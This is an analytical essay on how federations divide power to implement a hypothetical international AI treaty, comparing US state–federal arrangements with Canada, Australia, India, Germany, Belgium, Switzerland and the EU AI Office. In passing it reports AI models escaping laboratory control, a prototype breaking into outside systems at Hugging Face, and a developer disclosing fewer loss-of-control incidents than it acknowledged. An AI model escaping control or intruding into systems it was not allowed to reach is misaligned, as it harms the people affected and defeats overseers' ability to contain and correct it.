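The United States has combined state regulators with international inspection before. Section 274 of the Atomic Energy Act, added in 1959, lets the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) hand over part of its work to a state by agreement with the governor. Kentucky signed the first agreement in 1962, and about 40 states now have one. These Agreement States license most of the country's users of radioactive material, including hospitals, makers of industrial gauges and holders of small amounts of uranium or plutonium. The NRC still regulates reactors, imports and exports, and any quantity of nuclear material large enough to sustain a chain reaction.

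The governor must certify that the state's programme is adequate to protect health and safety, and the NRC must find it adequate and compatible with its own. The NRC then reviews each programme about every four years. It can rate a programme adequate, adequate but in need of improvement, or not adequate, and can suspend or end the agreement. A state can also return the work to the NRC, as Idaho did in 1991. The arrangement avoids commandeering because each state volunteers and the NRC regulates the companies itself wherever a state does not.

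International safeguards stay with the federal government. Section 274 provides that no agreement affects the NRC's authority to protect the "common defense and security" or to guard against the diversion of nuclear material. The United States has had a safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) since 1980, and an additional protocol since 2009. The NRC implements both through 10 CFR Part 75, which applies to companies with state licences as well as federal ones. A uranium mill in Utah, for example, gets its licence from the state but must give the federal government information for the country's declarations. If the IAEA wants to visit a site, it asks the federal government, and federal law requires the company to let the inspectors in.

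The programme also solves the problem of getting states to forward reports. When a licensee tells an Agreement State about a serious event, such as the loss of a dangerous radioactive source, NRC procedures call for the state to report it to the NRC's operations centre within 24 hours. The NRC considers how well states do this when it reviews their programmes. This is a working American precedent for almost exactly the rule that Congress might be unable to order the Office of Emergency Services to follow.

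An AI version of the NRC's agreements with states could let California and New York supervise developers' day-to-day safety practices, while a federal office kept responsibility for declarations, treaty notices and access for foreign inspectors. This would first require a capable federal regulator. The NRC can bargain with states because it has expert staff, legal power over the companies and its own programme to fall back on. No federal AI body has all three, so the federal government now has little to delegate and could not take the work back if a state did it badly.

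The nuclear comparison is also imperfect because states mostly license materials that don't interest the IAEA, whereas an AI treaty would chiefly concern companies that states already regulate. The same laboratory would answer to California about its safety framework and to the federal office about its treaty declaration, and the two regulators would need to agree on what counted as an incident.

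### Company ownership and the federal register

Congress had no state programme to build on in company law. Americans form companies under state law, and most states have not asked who ultimately owns them. A criminal could put a house or a bank account in the name of a Delaware company, and the police would have no easy way to learn who owned the company.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, expects every country to make company ownership information available to its authorities. Its standards are not a treaty, but it sends assessors to its members and publishes their ratings. It rates each country as compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant on each standard. The United States was twice rated non-compliant on company ownership, and the fact that the gap was in state law did not excuse it.

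| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2006 | FATF rates the United States non-compliant on company ownership |
| December 2016 | FATF rates it non-compliant again, and its practical effectiveness as low |
| January 2021 | Congress passes the Corporate Transparency Act over President Trump's veto |
| January 2024 | The federal register begins to take reports |
| March 2024 | FATF raises the rating to largely compliant |
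| March 2025 | The Treasury exempts all companies formed in the United States |

Congress took more than fourteen years to act after the first rating. From 2008, Senator Carl Levin proposed bills that would have used federal security grants to make states collect owners' names. State officials who register companies objected, and the bills failed. The Corporate Transparency Act avoided the commandeering problem by instead requiring companies to report their owners to a bureau of the Treasury. States only had to tell people who form companies about the federal rule, as a condition of federal funds.

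In March 2025 the Treasury exempted more than 99% of the companies that the original rule had covered, leaving the register to cover only foreign companies registered to do business in the United States. The Treasury did not need a vote in Congress, because the act lets it exempt classes of companies by regulation if the Attorney General and the Homeland Security Secretary agree. FATF had given its better rating a year earlier, when the rule still covered domestic companies.

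New York's ownership law for limited liability companies borrowed its definitions from the federal act, so when the federal rule narrowed, the state's did too. SB 53's provision for accepting a federal reporting rule is safer, because California must withdraw its acceptance if the federal rule falls below the state's standard.

FATF's experience suggests that outside criticism can slowly push Congress to act but cannot keep a domestic rule in place. An AI statute should therefore include the reporting duty in its text and allow only exemptions that the treaty permits. Otherwise, a future administration could use regulations to empty the national authority's register while the United States was still a party to the treaty.

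### What states may agree with foreign governments

If the US federal government refuses to join a treaty, a state might want to take part alone. The Constitution forbids a state to "enter into any Treaty, Alliance, or Confederation". Under the Compact Clause, a state also needs the consent of Congress to make an "Agreement or Compact" with another state or a foreign power.

Courts apply the Compact Clause less strictly than its wording suggests. In Virginia v. Tennessee (1893), a boundary dispute, the Supreme Court said that states need Congress's consent only for agreements that tend to increase their political power at the expense of federal supremacy. States now have hundreds of arrangements with foreign governments on roads, firefighting, trade promotion and the environment, and Congress has approved few of them. Many are memoranda that say they create no legal obligations, and most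 lawyers regard these as outside the clause. In 2015, for example, California and the German Land of Baden-Württemberg started a non-binding memorandum on cutting greenhouse gases, which governments on several continents have since joined.

An older case gives less support to a state that wants to help a treaty organisation informally. In 1840 the Supreme Court considered whether Vermont's governor could hand George Holmes, a murder suspect, over to Canada, with which the state had no written agreement. The justices split equally and left the question unresolved. But Chief Justice Roger Taney, writing for four of them, thought that even an unwritten understanding with a foreign government could be a forbidden agreement.

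The best modern test is California's carbon market. The state limits the emissions of large polluters and lets them trade allowances. Since 2014 it has linked this market with Quebec's, so companies in one can use allowances issued by the other. In October 2019 the Trump administration sued, arguing that the agreement behind the link was an unlawful treaty or, failing that, a compact made without the consent of Congress.

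A federal district judge in Sacramento rejected both claims in March 2020. The judge found that the agreement did not resemble the political and military pacts that the ban on treaties was meant to stop. The judge also found that it was not a compact that needed consent, because California and Quebec could each change their own rules or leave, and neither had handed its regulatory power to a joint body. In July 2020 the judge rejected a further claim that the link interfered with foreign policy, since the federal government could not identify a clear federal policy that conflicted with the link. The government appealed, but the Biden administration dropped the case in 2021, so the decision is persuasive but does not bind other courts.

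Climate policy is the area where states have gone furthest without making any agreement. On 1 June 2017, when President Trump announced that the United States would leave the Paris climate agreement, the governors of California, New York and Washington formed the US Climate Alliance. They promised to do their share of the emissions cut the country had pledged, 26% to 28% below 2005 levels by 2025. Other governors joined, and a related campaign tallied the actions of states, cities and companies and presented the results at United Nations climate talks. But no state became a party to the Paris agreement, which is open only to countries and regional organisations such as the European Union. The governors made their promises to the public, and each could withdraw theirs by announcement.

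### California and a treaty without the United States

If the illustrative treaty came into force without the United States and its organisation asked California for an incident report, the state would have to refuse under SB 53's current list of permitted recipients. The office could send only its public annual summary.

The California legislature could add the treaty organisation to the list. A statute that let officials share reports at their discretion, without committing the state to anything, would probably not be an agreement under the Compact Clause. A binding promise to send every report within 72 hours would be riskier. California's link with Quebec survived partly because California kept control of its own rules, whereas this promise would bind a state officer to a timetable set by foreign governments. The federal government could also argue that California must leave such foreign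 affairs to the President.

Developers would object too. In 1984 the Supreme Court held that a government may owe compensation if it discloses trade secrets that a company gave it under a guarantee of confidentiality. California could reduce this risk by changing the rule only for future reports and removing technical secrets from those reports before sending them. It would also have to check federal export controls, which can cover technical information as well as products.

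The state would find it much harder to admit inspectors. It could pass a law giving its own officials a right of entry, with a warrant if a company refused, and let foreign experts come as their advisers. A developer could also invite them. But the federal government decides who gets a visa. It also decides which international organisations have legal immunity in the United States, and usually grants it only to organisations in which the country takes part. Any inspectors who were let in would come as ordinary visitors, so a company could sue them and a federal court could order them to hand over their notes.

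Congress could stop any of this. Under Murphy, it could not order California's legislature to repeal the sharing law, but it could forbid everyone in the country, including companies and state agencies, from giving frontier AI secrets to a foreign body. Such a ban resembles the law on drivers' data that the Supreme Court upheld in 2000, and it would override California's permission to share.

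## How other federations carry out treaties and AI rules

The US Congress can almost certainly pass the laws that an AI treaty would need, even on subjects that the states already regulate. Other national parliaments may not be able to. Joining a treaty does not give the Canadian Parliament power to legislate on matters that the provinces control, whereas the Australian and Indian parliaments do gain that power over matters that their states control. Germany, Belgium and Switzerland rely more on the agreement of their Länder, regions and cantons.

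### Canada and the Labour Conventions case

In 1935 Canada ratified three International Labour Organization conventions on working hours, weekly rest and minimum wages, and Parliament passed three acts to carry them out. Ontario and other provinces objected that employment contracts came under "property and civil rights", a subject the constitution gives to the provinces. The Supreme Court of Canada split three to three. The Judicial Committee of the Privy Council in London, then Canada's final court of appeal, struck down all three acts in January 1937.

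Lord Atkin, who gave the judgment, distinguished making a treaty from carrying it out. The federal government can bind Canada abroad on any subject. But in the British tradition a treaty does not change domestic law, so a legislature has to implement it. The constitution of 1867 divides the power to legislate by subject, and treaties are not one of the subjects. One clause did let Parliament implement treaties that the British Empire had made, but Canada had joined the labour conventions in its own name, so Parliament had in effect lost this power as Canada became more independent.

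Atkin feared that the federal government could otherwise take over any provincial subject by making a promise to a foreign government. Justice Scalia had the same fear about Congress in Bond. Atkin compared Canada to a ship that kept its "watertight compartments" even in foreign waters, meaning that making a treaty did not change the division of powers between Parliament and the provinces. Together they could carry out any treaty, but they would have to cooperate.

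Critics reply that the judgment makes Ottawa answer for promises that only the provinces can keep. Chief Justice Bora Laskin hinted in 1977 that the Supreme Court might reconsider the judgment, but in 2021 the Court confirmed that Parliament has no separate power to carry out treaties. Ottawa therefore usually consults the provinces before it ratifies a treaty on matters they control. Foreign governments have adapted too. The European Union asked for the provinces to join its trade talks with Canada because it wanted its companies to be able to sell to provincial governments.

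Canada's federal government may have to pay when a province breaks a treaty. In 2008, Newfoundland and Labrador took over the assets of AbitibiBowater, a paper company. The company brought a claim under the North American Free Trade Agreement, and the federal government settled it in 2010 for 130 million Canadian dollars without asking the province to repay the money.

### Federal powers that could reach AI in Canada

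Parliament could probably still carry out most of the illustrative treaty under its ordinary powers. Its criminal law power lets it prohibit dangerous conduct and attach a penalty. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld federal controls on toxic substances on this basis in 1997, and the same power would support a ban on hiding a loss-of-control incident. But the power suits prohibitions better than detailed supervision. In 2010 the Court struck down many provisions of a federal act on assisted reproduction because they regulated medical practice.

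Parliament may also legislate on matters of national concern. The Court upheld federal rules on marine pollution in 1988 and on carbon pricing in 2021 under this power. Judges ask whether the matter is distinct from provincial subjects, and whether one province's failure to act would seriously harm people elsewhere. AI incidents fit the second part of the test well, because a model that escapes from a laboratory in Alberta can attack a hospital in Nova Scotia. In 2021 the Court also accepted that treaty commitments can help show national concern, though they aren't decisive. It upheld the carbon law partly because the law set only a minimum standard, so a federal minimum standard for AI would be easier to defend than a limit on how strict provincial rules can be.

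The federal power over trade is a closer model for incident reports. In 2011 the Court rejected a single federal securities regulator because it would have taken over everyday supervision from the provinces. But the Court said Parliament could address risks to the whole financial system and collect data nationwide. Requiring a handful of large AI developers to report dangerous incidents resembles what the Court allowed. Parliament's first attempt at an AI law, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, combined trade rules with criminal offences, but the bill lapsed in January 2025 before any court could test it.

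### Australia's external affairs power

Australia's constitution gives the federal parliament power over "external affairs", and the High Court decided in 1983 that this includes carrying out treaties on subjects that otherwise belong to the states. The case concerned a hydroelectric dam that Tasmania planned to build on the Gordon River. The area had joined the World Heritage List in December 1982, under a United Nations treaty on protecting natural and cultural sites. A new federal government passed an act to stop the dam, and Tasmania argued that land use and electricity were state matters.

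The High Court ruled against Tasmania by four votes to three. Tasmania had warned, much as Atkin had, that the federal government could gain power over any subject by signing a treaty about it. The majority thought this was less dangerous than leaving the country unable to keep its treaty commitments. The dissenters thought the ruling would upset the federal balance.

The Court required that an act relying on this power be reasonably suited to carrying out the treaty, and it struck down some of the provisions against Tasmania for going further. Under later judgments, a treaty must also be specific enough to direct what the parliament does, and federal law may not cripple the Australian states' ability to govern. An act that copied the illustrative treaty's four duties would easily meet these conditions. The treaty could not justify an act regulating every chatbot, but the federal power over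 companies might support one.

Australia's constitution does not require the federal government to consult the states about treaties, but an agreement between them has provided for consultation since 1996. Since that year, a parliamentary committee has also examined treaties before they bind the country. One federal office, the Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office, deals with the international inspectors for both nuclear materials and chemical weapons. It would be a natural choice to carry out an AI treaty, because its staff already know how to take foreign inspectors into a private plant.

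### India's Article 253

Article 253 of India's constitution lets the national Parliament make any law for any part of the country to carry out a treaty or a decision of an international conference, even on subjects otherwise reserved to the states. Parliament passed its 1981 air pollution act to carry out decisions of the 1972 Stockholm conference on the environment, which produced a declaration but no binding treaty. So a declaration from an AI summit might be enough to support a national reporting law.

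India's national government can also require state officials to carry out national law, which the ban on commandeering prevents in the United States. Articles 256 and 257 of India's constitution let the national government direct states to comply with national law, and Parliament can confer duties directly on state officers. A national authority in New Delhi could therefore have the legal power to order a regulator in Karnataka, where much of the country's technology industry is based, to forward an incident report within an hour.

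A state's political consent can still matter. In 2011 India was about to agree with Bangladesh on sharing the water of the Teesta river, which flows through West Bengal. The state's chief minister objected, and the national government, which needed her party's support at the time, did not sign, even though Article 253 would have let Parliament carry out the deal. An Indian state that hosted most of the country's AI developers could have similar influence over a treaty on inspections.

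### Germany and the Lindau agreement

Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, puts the federation in charge of foreign relations. It also lets the states (Länder) make treaties on subjects they can legislate on, with the federal government's consent. The text is unclear on whether the federation can also make treaties on those subjects, or pass the laws to carry them out.

In the Reich Concordat, a 1933 treaty with the Vatican, Germany promised to protect Catholic schools. Lower Saxony passed a school law in 1954 that the federal government thought broke this promise. In March 1957 the Federal Constitutional Court held that the Concordat still bound Germany, but that the Länder owed the federation no duty to respect the Concordat's provisions on schools. Germany could therefore breach the treaty and have no domestic means of correcting the breach.

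The federation and the Länder reached a compromise at Lindau that November, though neither gave up its reading of the Basic Law. The Länder agreed that the federation could negotiate treaties on their exclusive subjects, and the federation agreed to obtain their consent before such a treaty became binding. It also promised to involve them early and to keep them informed about other treaties that affected their essential interests. A standing commission of Land representatives handles the requests for consent.

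Under the agreement, the federation and the Länder settle their disagreements while Germany can still decline to join a treaty. Once a Land has consented, the constitutional principle of federal loyalty obliges it to do its part. The federation normally waits for every Land to consent, which causes delay. Most duties in an AI treaty would avoid that delay because they would regulate business, a shared subject on which federal law prevails. However, the Länder control schools and most of the police, and their dispute with the federal government over the EU AI Act concerned the use of AI by these bodies.

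### Germany's authorities under the EU AI Act

The AI Act applies in Germany without a German statute, but each EU country must name enforcement authorities and a single point of contact. This resembles a treaty requirement to name a national authority. The deadline was August 2025, but Germany's implementing law, the KI-MIG, took effect almost a year late, on 29 July 2026.

The first drafts put the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), which regulates telecommunications and energy networks, in charge of supervising AI, even AI that Land authorities used themselves. The Land data protection authorities attacked the plan in *Scharfe Kritik von Landesdatenschutzbehörden* (Datenschutzaufsichtsbehörden der Länder, 2025), arguing that the AI Act had already given them the task of supervising AI in sensitive areas such as policing. In October 2025 they and their federal counterpart raised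 a constitutional objection in the Datenschutzkonferenz's *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2025). Under the Basic Law, the Länder normally carry out federal laws themselves. The federation had relied on its power over economic matters, but a police force that builds a face recognition system for its own use is not taking part in a market.

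Hamburg agreed that uniform enforcement would be better but raised the same objection. It said full centralisation required either a treaty between the federation and the Länder or an amendment to the Basic Law. The federal ministry had considered such a treaty and rejected it for lack of time.

The federal government gave way and left supervision of Land bodies to authorities that the Länder would choose. The Bundesrat, which represents the Länder in the federal legislature, objected to the result in March 2026. Bundestag's *Stellungnahme des Bundesrates und Gegenäußerung der Bundesregierung* (2026) records its objections and the government's replies. The Bundesrat feared that supervision would be split among many small authorities competing for scarce experts, and that up to 16 of them might separately assess one piece of tax software that a single Land had written for all the others. It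 also objected to the cost. The Nationaler Normenkontrollrat (2026), which checks the cost of German legislation, estimated the yearly cost at about €33.1 million for the Länder and €15.9 million for the federation. It estimated the Länder's start-up costs at only €28,000, which the Bundesrat called unrealistic.

These complaints can be partly reconciled, because the Länder would accept a central supervisor that they had agreed to. The Bundesrat asked for a clause that let them transfer supervision to the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur) by treaty. The government said it would consider this, but the final law has no such clause. According to the Bundesnetzagentur (2026), the Länder may still delegate supervision to it.

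Parliament passed the law in June, as ntv's *Bundesnetzagentur wird zentrale Aufsichtsbehörde für Künstliche Intelligenz in Deutschland* (2026) reported, and the Bundesrat let it through by 10 July, according to Mittelstand Cafe's *KI-MIG* (2026). The final text is in Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). It makes the Federal Network Agency the supervisor of AI systems unless another authority has the task:

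- Existing federal and Land regulators supervise AI in products such as machinery and medical devices.
- The federal financial regulator supervises AI that banks and insurers use directly in regulated financial business.
- Land authorities supervise AI in the Länder's own public bodies and most AI that media companies use for journalism or advertising.
- An independent chamber in the Federal Network Agency supervises high-risk AI in policing, border control, justice and elections, except where Land bodies use it.

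The data protection authorities had wanted to do the chamber's work. Instead, its three members are the president and vice-presidents of the Federal Network Agency, who may not take instructions in this role. The Bundesrat doubted that this met the AI Act's requirements for independence, while the federal government maintained that it did.

The law links these authorities more closely than American law links California to the federal government. They must share findings that may matter to one another's work, and may exchange trade secrets where strictly necessary. They send most of the reports they owe under the AI Act through the Federal Network Agency, using its forms, and the agency passes questions from Brussels to the right authority. SB 53 only permits California's office to share a report. Unlike any American AI regulator, German authorities can also enter business premises during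 working hours, or at other times to prevent urgent danger, and can bring outside technical helpers.

But the contact point cannot order a Land authority to answer it. The agency's coordination centre gives expert help on request and encourages authorities to interpret the AI Act consistently. In an amendment printed by the Bundestag, legislators added a federal-Land committee on AI to the tools the centre may use. Warnings about unsafe systems that affect other EU countries go through the federal institute for occupational safety instead. A foreign official with an urgent question might therefore have to find out which German office has the answer. The federal government must evaluate the whole structure by late January 2028.

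### Direct supervision by the EU's AI Office

This dispute hardly affected the developers of frontier models, because neither the German federal government nor the Länder supervise them under the EU AI Act. *Article 88* gives the European Commission exclusive power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, and the Commission must entrust this work to its AI Office. A national authority that needs help with a model can ask the Commission to use its powers.

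Those powers became enforceable on 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the AI Office can demand documents, get access to models, require companies to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A Commission regulation on EUR-Lex covers how the Commission and its independent experts get access to a model, which can include its source code.

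In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) amended the EU AI Act and centralised more of the work. Under the amended *Article 75*, the AI Office alone supervises certain AI systems as well as models. These include systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and AI in very large online platforms and search engines. The office will also receive reports of serious incidents, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists law enforcement, border management, financial institutions and the administration of justice among the uses that stay with national authorities. These exceptions are similar to the areas at issue in the German dispute.

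A frontier developer in Munich would report an incident to the AI Office in Brussels, so Bavaria and the Federal Network Agency could not both claim authority over the model, and neither could hold up the report. However, the AI Office does not work for Germany. If Germany alone had joined the illustrative treaty, its national authority would have 72 hours to give notice of an incident while the AI Office held the file, and it would need a right to a copy. The European Union could avoid this by joining the treaty itself, as it has joined the Council of Europe's AI convention, and making the AI Office its authority. Inspectors would probably still need a German official or judge to enter a data centre in Frankfurt.

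The arrangement also depends on one office having enough staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which judged the planned staff and budget inadequate and called for at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Under the July amendment, the Commission is to give the office adequate staff, money and technology, according to the European Parliament.

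### Belgium's regional assent

Belgium gives its constituent units more power over treaties than any other country in this comparison. Since 1993 its regions and language communities have made their own treaties on the subjects they govern. Federal laws do not outrank regional ones, so the federal parliament cannot override a region to carry out a treaty on a regional subject.

Belgian lawyers call a treaty "mixed" if it covers both federal subjects and regional or community ones. A cooperation agreement of March 1994 sets out how Belgium negotiates and signs mixed treaties, and every parliament whose powers a treaty affects must assent before Belgium can ratify it. An AI treaty would probably be mixed, because criminal law is largely federal while the regions control economic policy, building permits and much of research.

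In October 2016 the parliament of Wallonia, a Belgian region of about 3.6 million people, refused to let the Belgian government sign the trade agreement between the European Union and Canada. The Union needed all its members' signatures, so it had to postpone a summit with Canada. The Belgian governments settled their differences within days, after Wallonia won a declaration on how the agreement would work, and the Union and Canada signed on 30 October. One region can therefore extract concessions from the whole Union, although the region has then accepted the resulting commitment.

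Belgium carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention through a cooperation agreement between the federal government and its three regions (Flanders, Wallonia and Brussels). The federal government conducts relations with the OPCW and controls customs and most criminal law. The regions issue environmental permits to chemical plants and license most exports of arms and of goods with both civil and military uses. An inspection or a suspicious export can therefore involve both levels, which makes the agreement necessary. A similar agreement for AI could name the office that receives a developer's report and set a deadline for the report to reach the federal authority.

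Belgium's constitution also lets the federal authorities temporarily act in place of a region or community, and recover the cost, if an international court finds that the region or community put Belgium in breach of its obligations. The federal authorities must normally have given it formal notice three months earlier and involved it in the court case. This protects other countries better than Canadian law does, but it would come years too late to help with a 72-hour notice.

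### Switzerland's cantons and the AI convention

The Swiss federal government can conclude treaties on any subject, including those that belong to the cantons. Article 55 of the constitution requires it to inform and consult the cantons in good time when a foreign policy decision affects their powers or essential interests. The cantons' views carry particular weight when their powers are affected, and they can take part in the negotiations. The cantonal governments usually prepare a joint position through a conference they founded in 1993.

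A treaty becomes part of Swiss law once it binds the country, and courts can apply its provisions directly if they are precise enough. If a treaty on a cantonal subject needs further legislation, the cantons generally have to pass that legislation, and a federal act requires them to do so in time. For many important treaties, 50,000 citizens or eight cantons have 100 days to demand a national referendum.

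Switzerland is using this system for the Council of Europe's AI convention. The federal government decided in February 2025 to ratify the convention and signed it the following month. It chose to amend existing laws, mostly sector by sector, instead of copying the EU AI Act. It asked its ministries for a draft by the end of 2026. Cantons, parties and interest groups can comment on the draft before it goes to parliament. The convention will apply mainly to public bodies, many of which are cantonal, such as police forces, schools and hospitals.

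This timetable shows how slow careful consultation can be. Nearly two years will have passed between the decision to ratify and the first draft law, with a parliamentary debate and possibly a referendum still to come. That may be acceptable for a convention on rights, but a treaty written in response to a dangerous model might need to take effect much sooner.

### The six systems compared

In the table, the authorities for Canada, Australia, India and Belgium deal with the Chemical Weapons Convention, while the German authority is the country's contact point for the EU AI Act.

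| Country | Can the centre legislate on its units' subjects to carry out a treaty? | Duty to consult | Designated authority | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | No. It must use its ordinary powers. | By custom | An office in the foreign ministry | Duties that only provinces can enact |
| Australia | Yes, if the law suits the treaty | By agreement between governments | Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office | Rules that go beyond the treaty need another power |
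| India | Yes | None in the constitution | National authority (NACWC) | Political resistance from Indian states |
| Germany | Disputed for exclusive Land subjects, but yes for most business regulation | Land consent under the Lindau agreement | Federal Network Agency | No power to give Land authorities orders |
| Belgium | No, except temporarily after an international judgment | Assent of every parliament affected | Federal authority, working with the regions | One region can block ratification |
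| Switzerland | Partly. It can make the treaty, but cantons generally legislate on their own subjects. | Constitutional duty | Not yet settled for the AI convention | Slow or uneven cantonal legislation |

Direct supervision of frontier developers is the most useful feature to copy, because a treaty on dangerous models concerns a few companies, not every school or police force that uses AI. Canada and the United States could do this under powers their federal legislatures probably already have. Provinces and states could keep control of how their own public bodies use AI, as the Länder do, without delaying a treaty notice.

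For the remaining subjects, a federal government could borrow from the Lindau agreement by asking its constituent units for consent before ratification, but only for duties that they alone can perform. California might agree in advance to forward reports and help inspectors with state permits, while Congress legislated on everything else. Asking for consent to the whole treaty, as Belgium must for a mixed treaty, would give every unit a chance to delay it.

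Germany's duty to share findings could also work elsewhere if the law added a deadline in hours. India's power to give directions to its states would be even faster in an emergency, but Congress cannot copy it because the U.S. Constitution bars the federal government from commandeering states.

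## Whether one accountable authority needs one regulator

Most supporters of a single national AI regulator point to the cost of complying with many state laws. A treaty would give them a further argument, which has three premises:

1. Other countries need one body that can answer for the United States.
2. That body needs complete and timely information about developers, and the power to compel them.
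3. Parallel state regulators get in the way of both.

The conclusion is that federal law should displace state laws on frontier AI. The first two premises are largely right, but they support creating a federal regulator, not abolishing the state ones. The case for displacing state law therefore depends on how much harm the state regulators do.

### Published positions on uniform rules

The White House has made mainly economic arguments. President Trump's December 2025 order raised concerns that a patchwork of state laws could burden companies, affect interstate commerce and slow innovation, according to the National Governors Association's *In Summary*. Representative Jay Obernolte said his FRONTIER Act would give developers "clear rules of the road", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

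OpenAI has come closer to the treaty argument, though its position has changed. In a letter to Governor Newsom, OpenAI (2025) compared state AI rules to separate state regulations holding up the Space Race. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) was friendlier to the states, proposing that Congress adopt the elements their frontier laws share and then preempt state laws on the same risks. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Chris Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, wrote that a national standard would be the foundation for a global framework led by the United States, and that states should not be "making national security decisions on behalf of the whole country".

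By September, Lehane wanted states to act until Congress did, and he endorsed California's two AI auditing bills (*The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, 2026). According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills because national and international standards were still developing.

New York's attorney general, Letitia James, has made one of the broadest claims by a state official, saying that every state should be able to "enact and enforce its own AI regulations", according to Carrier Management (2025), an insurance trade magazine. In a letter to Congress quoted by the local news site Morristown Minute, the bipartisan group of 36 attorneys general she led warned that federal inaction combined with rushed, broad preemption "risks disastrous consequences for our communities".

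Safety groups took a similar position on the June draft of the Great American AI Act. Roll Call reported that Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called its preemption of state laws a "generational mistake". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

Other state officials would give up more authority. In *Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress*, Colorado's attorney general wrote that the best framework would preempt state authority in most areas and let state attorneys general enforce the federal standards. He opposed broad preemption until such a framework existed. In November 2026 the National Governors Association called for a federal framework for national risks, with states protecting consumers, workers and children, according to *'Humans must stay in control'* (Stanciuc, 2026).

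Legal scholars also disagree. Frazier denies that federal inaction entitles the states to act. Bullock opposes broad preemption but would accept what he calls one-to-one preemption, in which Congress displaces state rules on audits, transparency and incident reports only by enacting strong federal rules on the same subjects. Weiser, Bullock and OpenAI could therefore all accept some displacement of state law, but they differ over how much Congress should displace and what must exist first.

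### One body to answer abroad

Other countries need a single point of contact, since a foreign government with an urgent question can't call fifty state capitals. That contact doesn't have to be the regulator. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the US State Department already handles contact with other governments while the Commerce Department regulates industry, and the United States is responsible for a breach by either.

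A better version of the premise is that a Chinese negotiator might not trust the U.S. government to secure California's cooperation. The European Union had a similar concern when it wanted Canada's provinces at its trade talks. However, Congress could remove most of that doubt by placing the treaty's duties directly on developers, whether or not the states also regulated them. Foreign governments also have reason to doubt federal promises, as the Treasury's retreat on company ownership reporting showed.

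A state can also contradict the national authority in public. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the state's complaint, OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27. If the national authority had relied on the public figure and notified the treaty organisation of 27 incidents, other governments would have read the higher number in an American court filing. That would have embarrassed the State Department, but those governments would also have known to ask about the other 50 or so.

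### Complete information and the power to compel

This premise is sound, because a national authority will fail at its job if it cannot get information or make a company act. The authority could use another agency's powers if that agency had a duty to help by a set deadline. But Congress may lack the power to impose such a duty on a state office, which is a strong reason to have a federal regulator.

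Expertise is another reason. Bullock argues that the federal government has far more regulatory capacity than any state, and that Congress should start building AI expertise now because doing so will take more than a few months. OpenAI argues that only the federal government has classified intelligence, secure computers for testing dangerous abilities, and the means to coordinate with other countries. If a model helped someone design a pathogen, for example, a California state official might not be allowed to see the intelligence needed to judge how serious that was.

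A single federal rule can still leave gaps. OpenAI's blueprint would require reports of critical safety incidents "involving deployed models". Read literally, this wording excludes a prototype used only within a company, like the one that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. After the attack, Lehane supported a wider rule that would require developers to notify any organisation whose systems their models broke into during development or testing.

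The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, found that OpenAI's blueprint left "severe risk" undefined and "critical safety incident" unclear. It noted that in 2022 Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, and that four years later the government still had no settled definition of a reportable incident. Like Carson's group, the institute warned of a gap if Congress displaces state law before the federal system works.

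### Whether state regulators get in the way

State regulators can interfere with a national authority in several ways, some easier to fix than others. Differing definitions are a nuisance that Congress can mostly remove. A developer's engineers may have to apply four different legal tests during the first 72 hours of an incident, when they should be containing the model. But if companies report directly to the national authority, a state's definition cannot delay the treaty notice.

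Repeated disclosure of secrets is harder to fix. Suppose each office that holds a developer's confidential files has a 2% chance of a serious leak in any year, and that the risks are independent. With one federal office and three state offices, the chance of at least one serious leak in a year is about 8%. With twenty offices, it is about 33%. States can reduce the risk by asking only for what they will use. Their officials could also read the most sensitive papers on a federal computer without keeping copies.

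More offices also make it harder for an incident to stay hidden. If a federal office missed 30 percent of incidents and a state office independently missed half, both would miss 15 percent. That benefit would mostly disappear if both relied on the same report from the company, since a company that hid an incident from one would hide it from the other. States add most when they look for information in a different way from the federal office. For example, California's attorney general learned of the 80 incidents through an investigation, and California law protects employees who report dangers.

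Conflicting orders are the most serious problem. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, criticises a 2026 order by Governor Newsom that lets California's chief information security officer disregard federal warnings about risky suppliers if he considers them improper. The officer has no access to the classified intelligence behind those warnings. The order covers only the state's own purchases, so it does not give companies contradictory instructions, and R Street concedes that the federal government had recently misused such warnings. But if California gained the power to shut down models, as its officials recommended in November, state and federal officials could have a similar disagreement over a dangerous model and a team of foreign inspectors.

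These problems justify displacing only some state rules. A federal rule that overrides contradictory state orders would leave California's protection for employees untouched. Uniform rules also do not require a single enforcer. In Weiser's proposal, fifty attorneys general could sue under one federal definition.

### Three designs

Congress could divide the work in three main ways. In all three, a national authority would make declarations, send notices and receive inspectors.

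- **Exclusive federal control.** One federal regulator supervises developers, and Congress displaces all state laws written for frontier AI. States keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and public nuisance.
- **A federal floor.** Every developer reports to the federal regulator and must admit inspectors. States may add stricter rules and enforce them.
- **Delegation to approved states.** The federal regulator lets states with adequate programmes supervise safety practices, on the model of the nuclear Agreement States. It supervises developers itself everywhere else.

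The differences between these designs matter most when something goes wrong. Three hypothetical cases test them.

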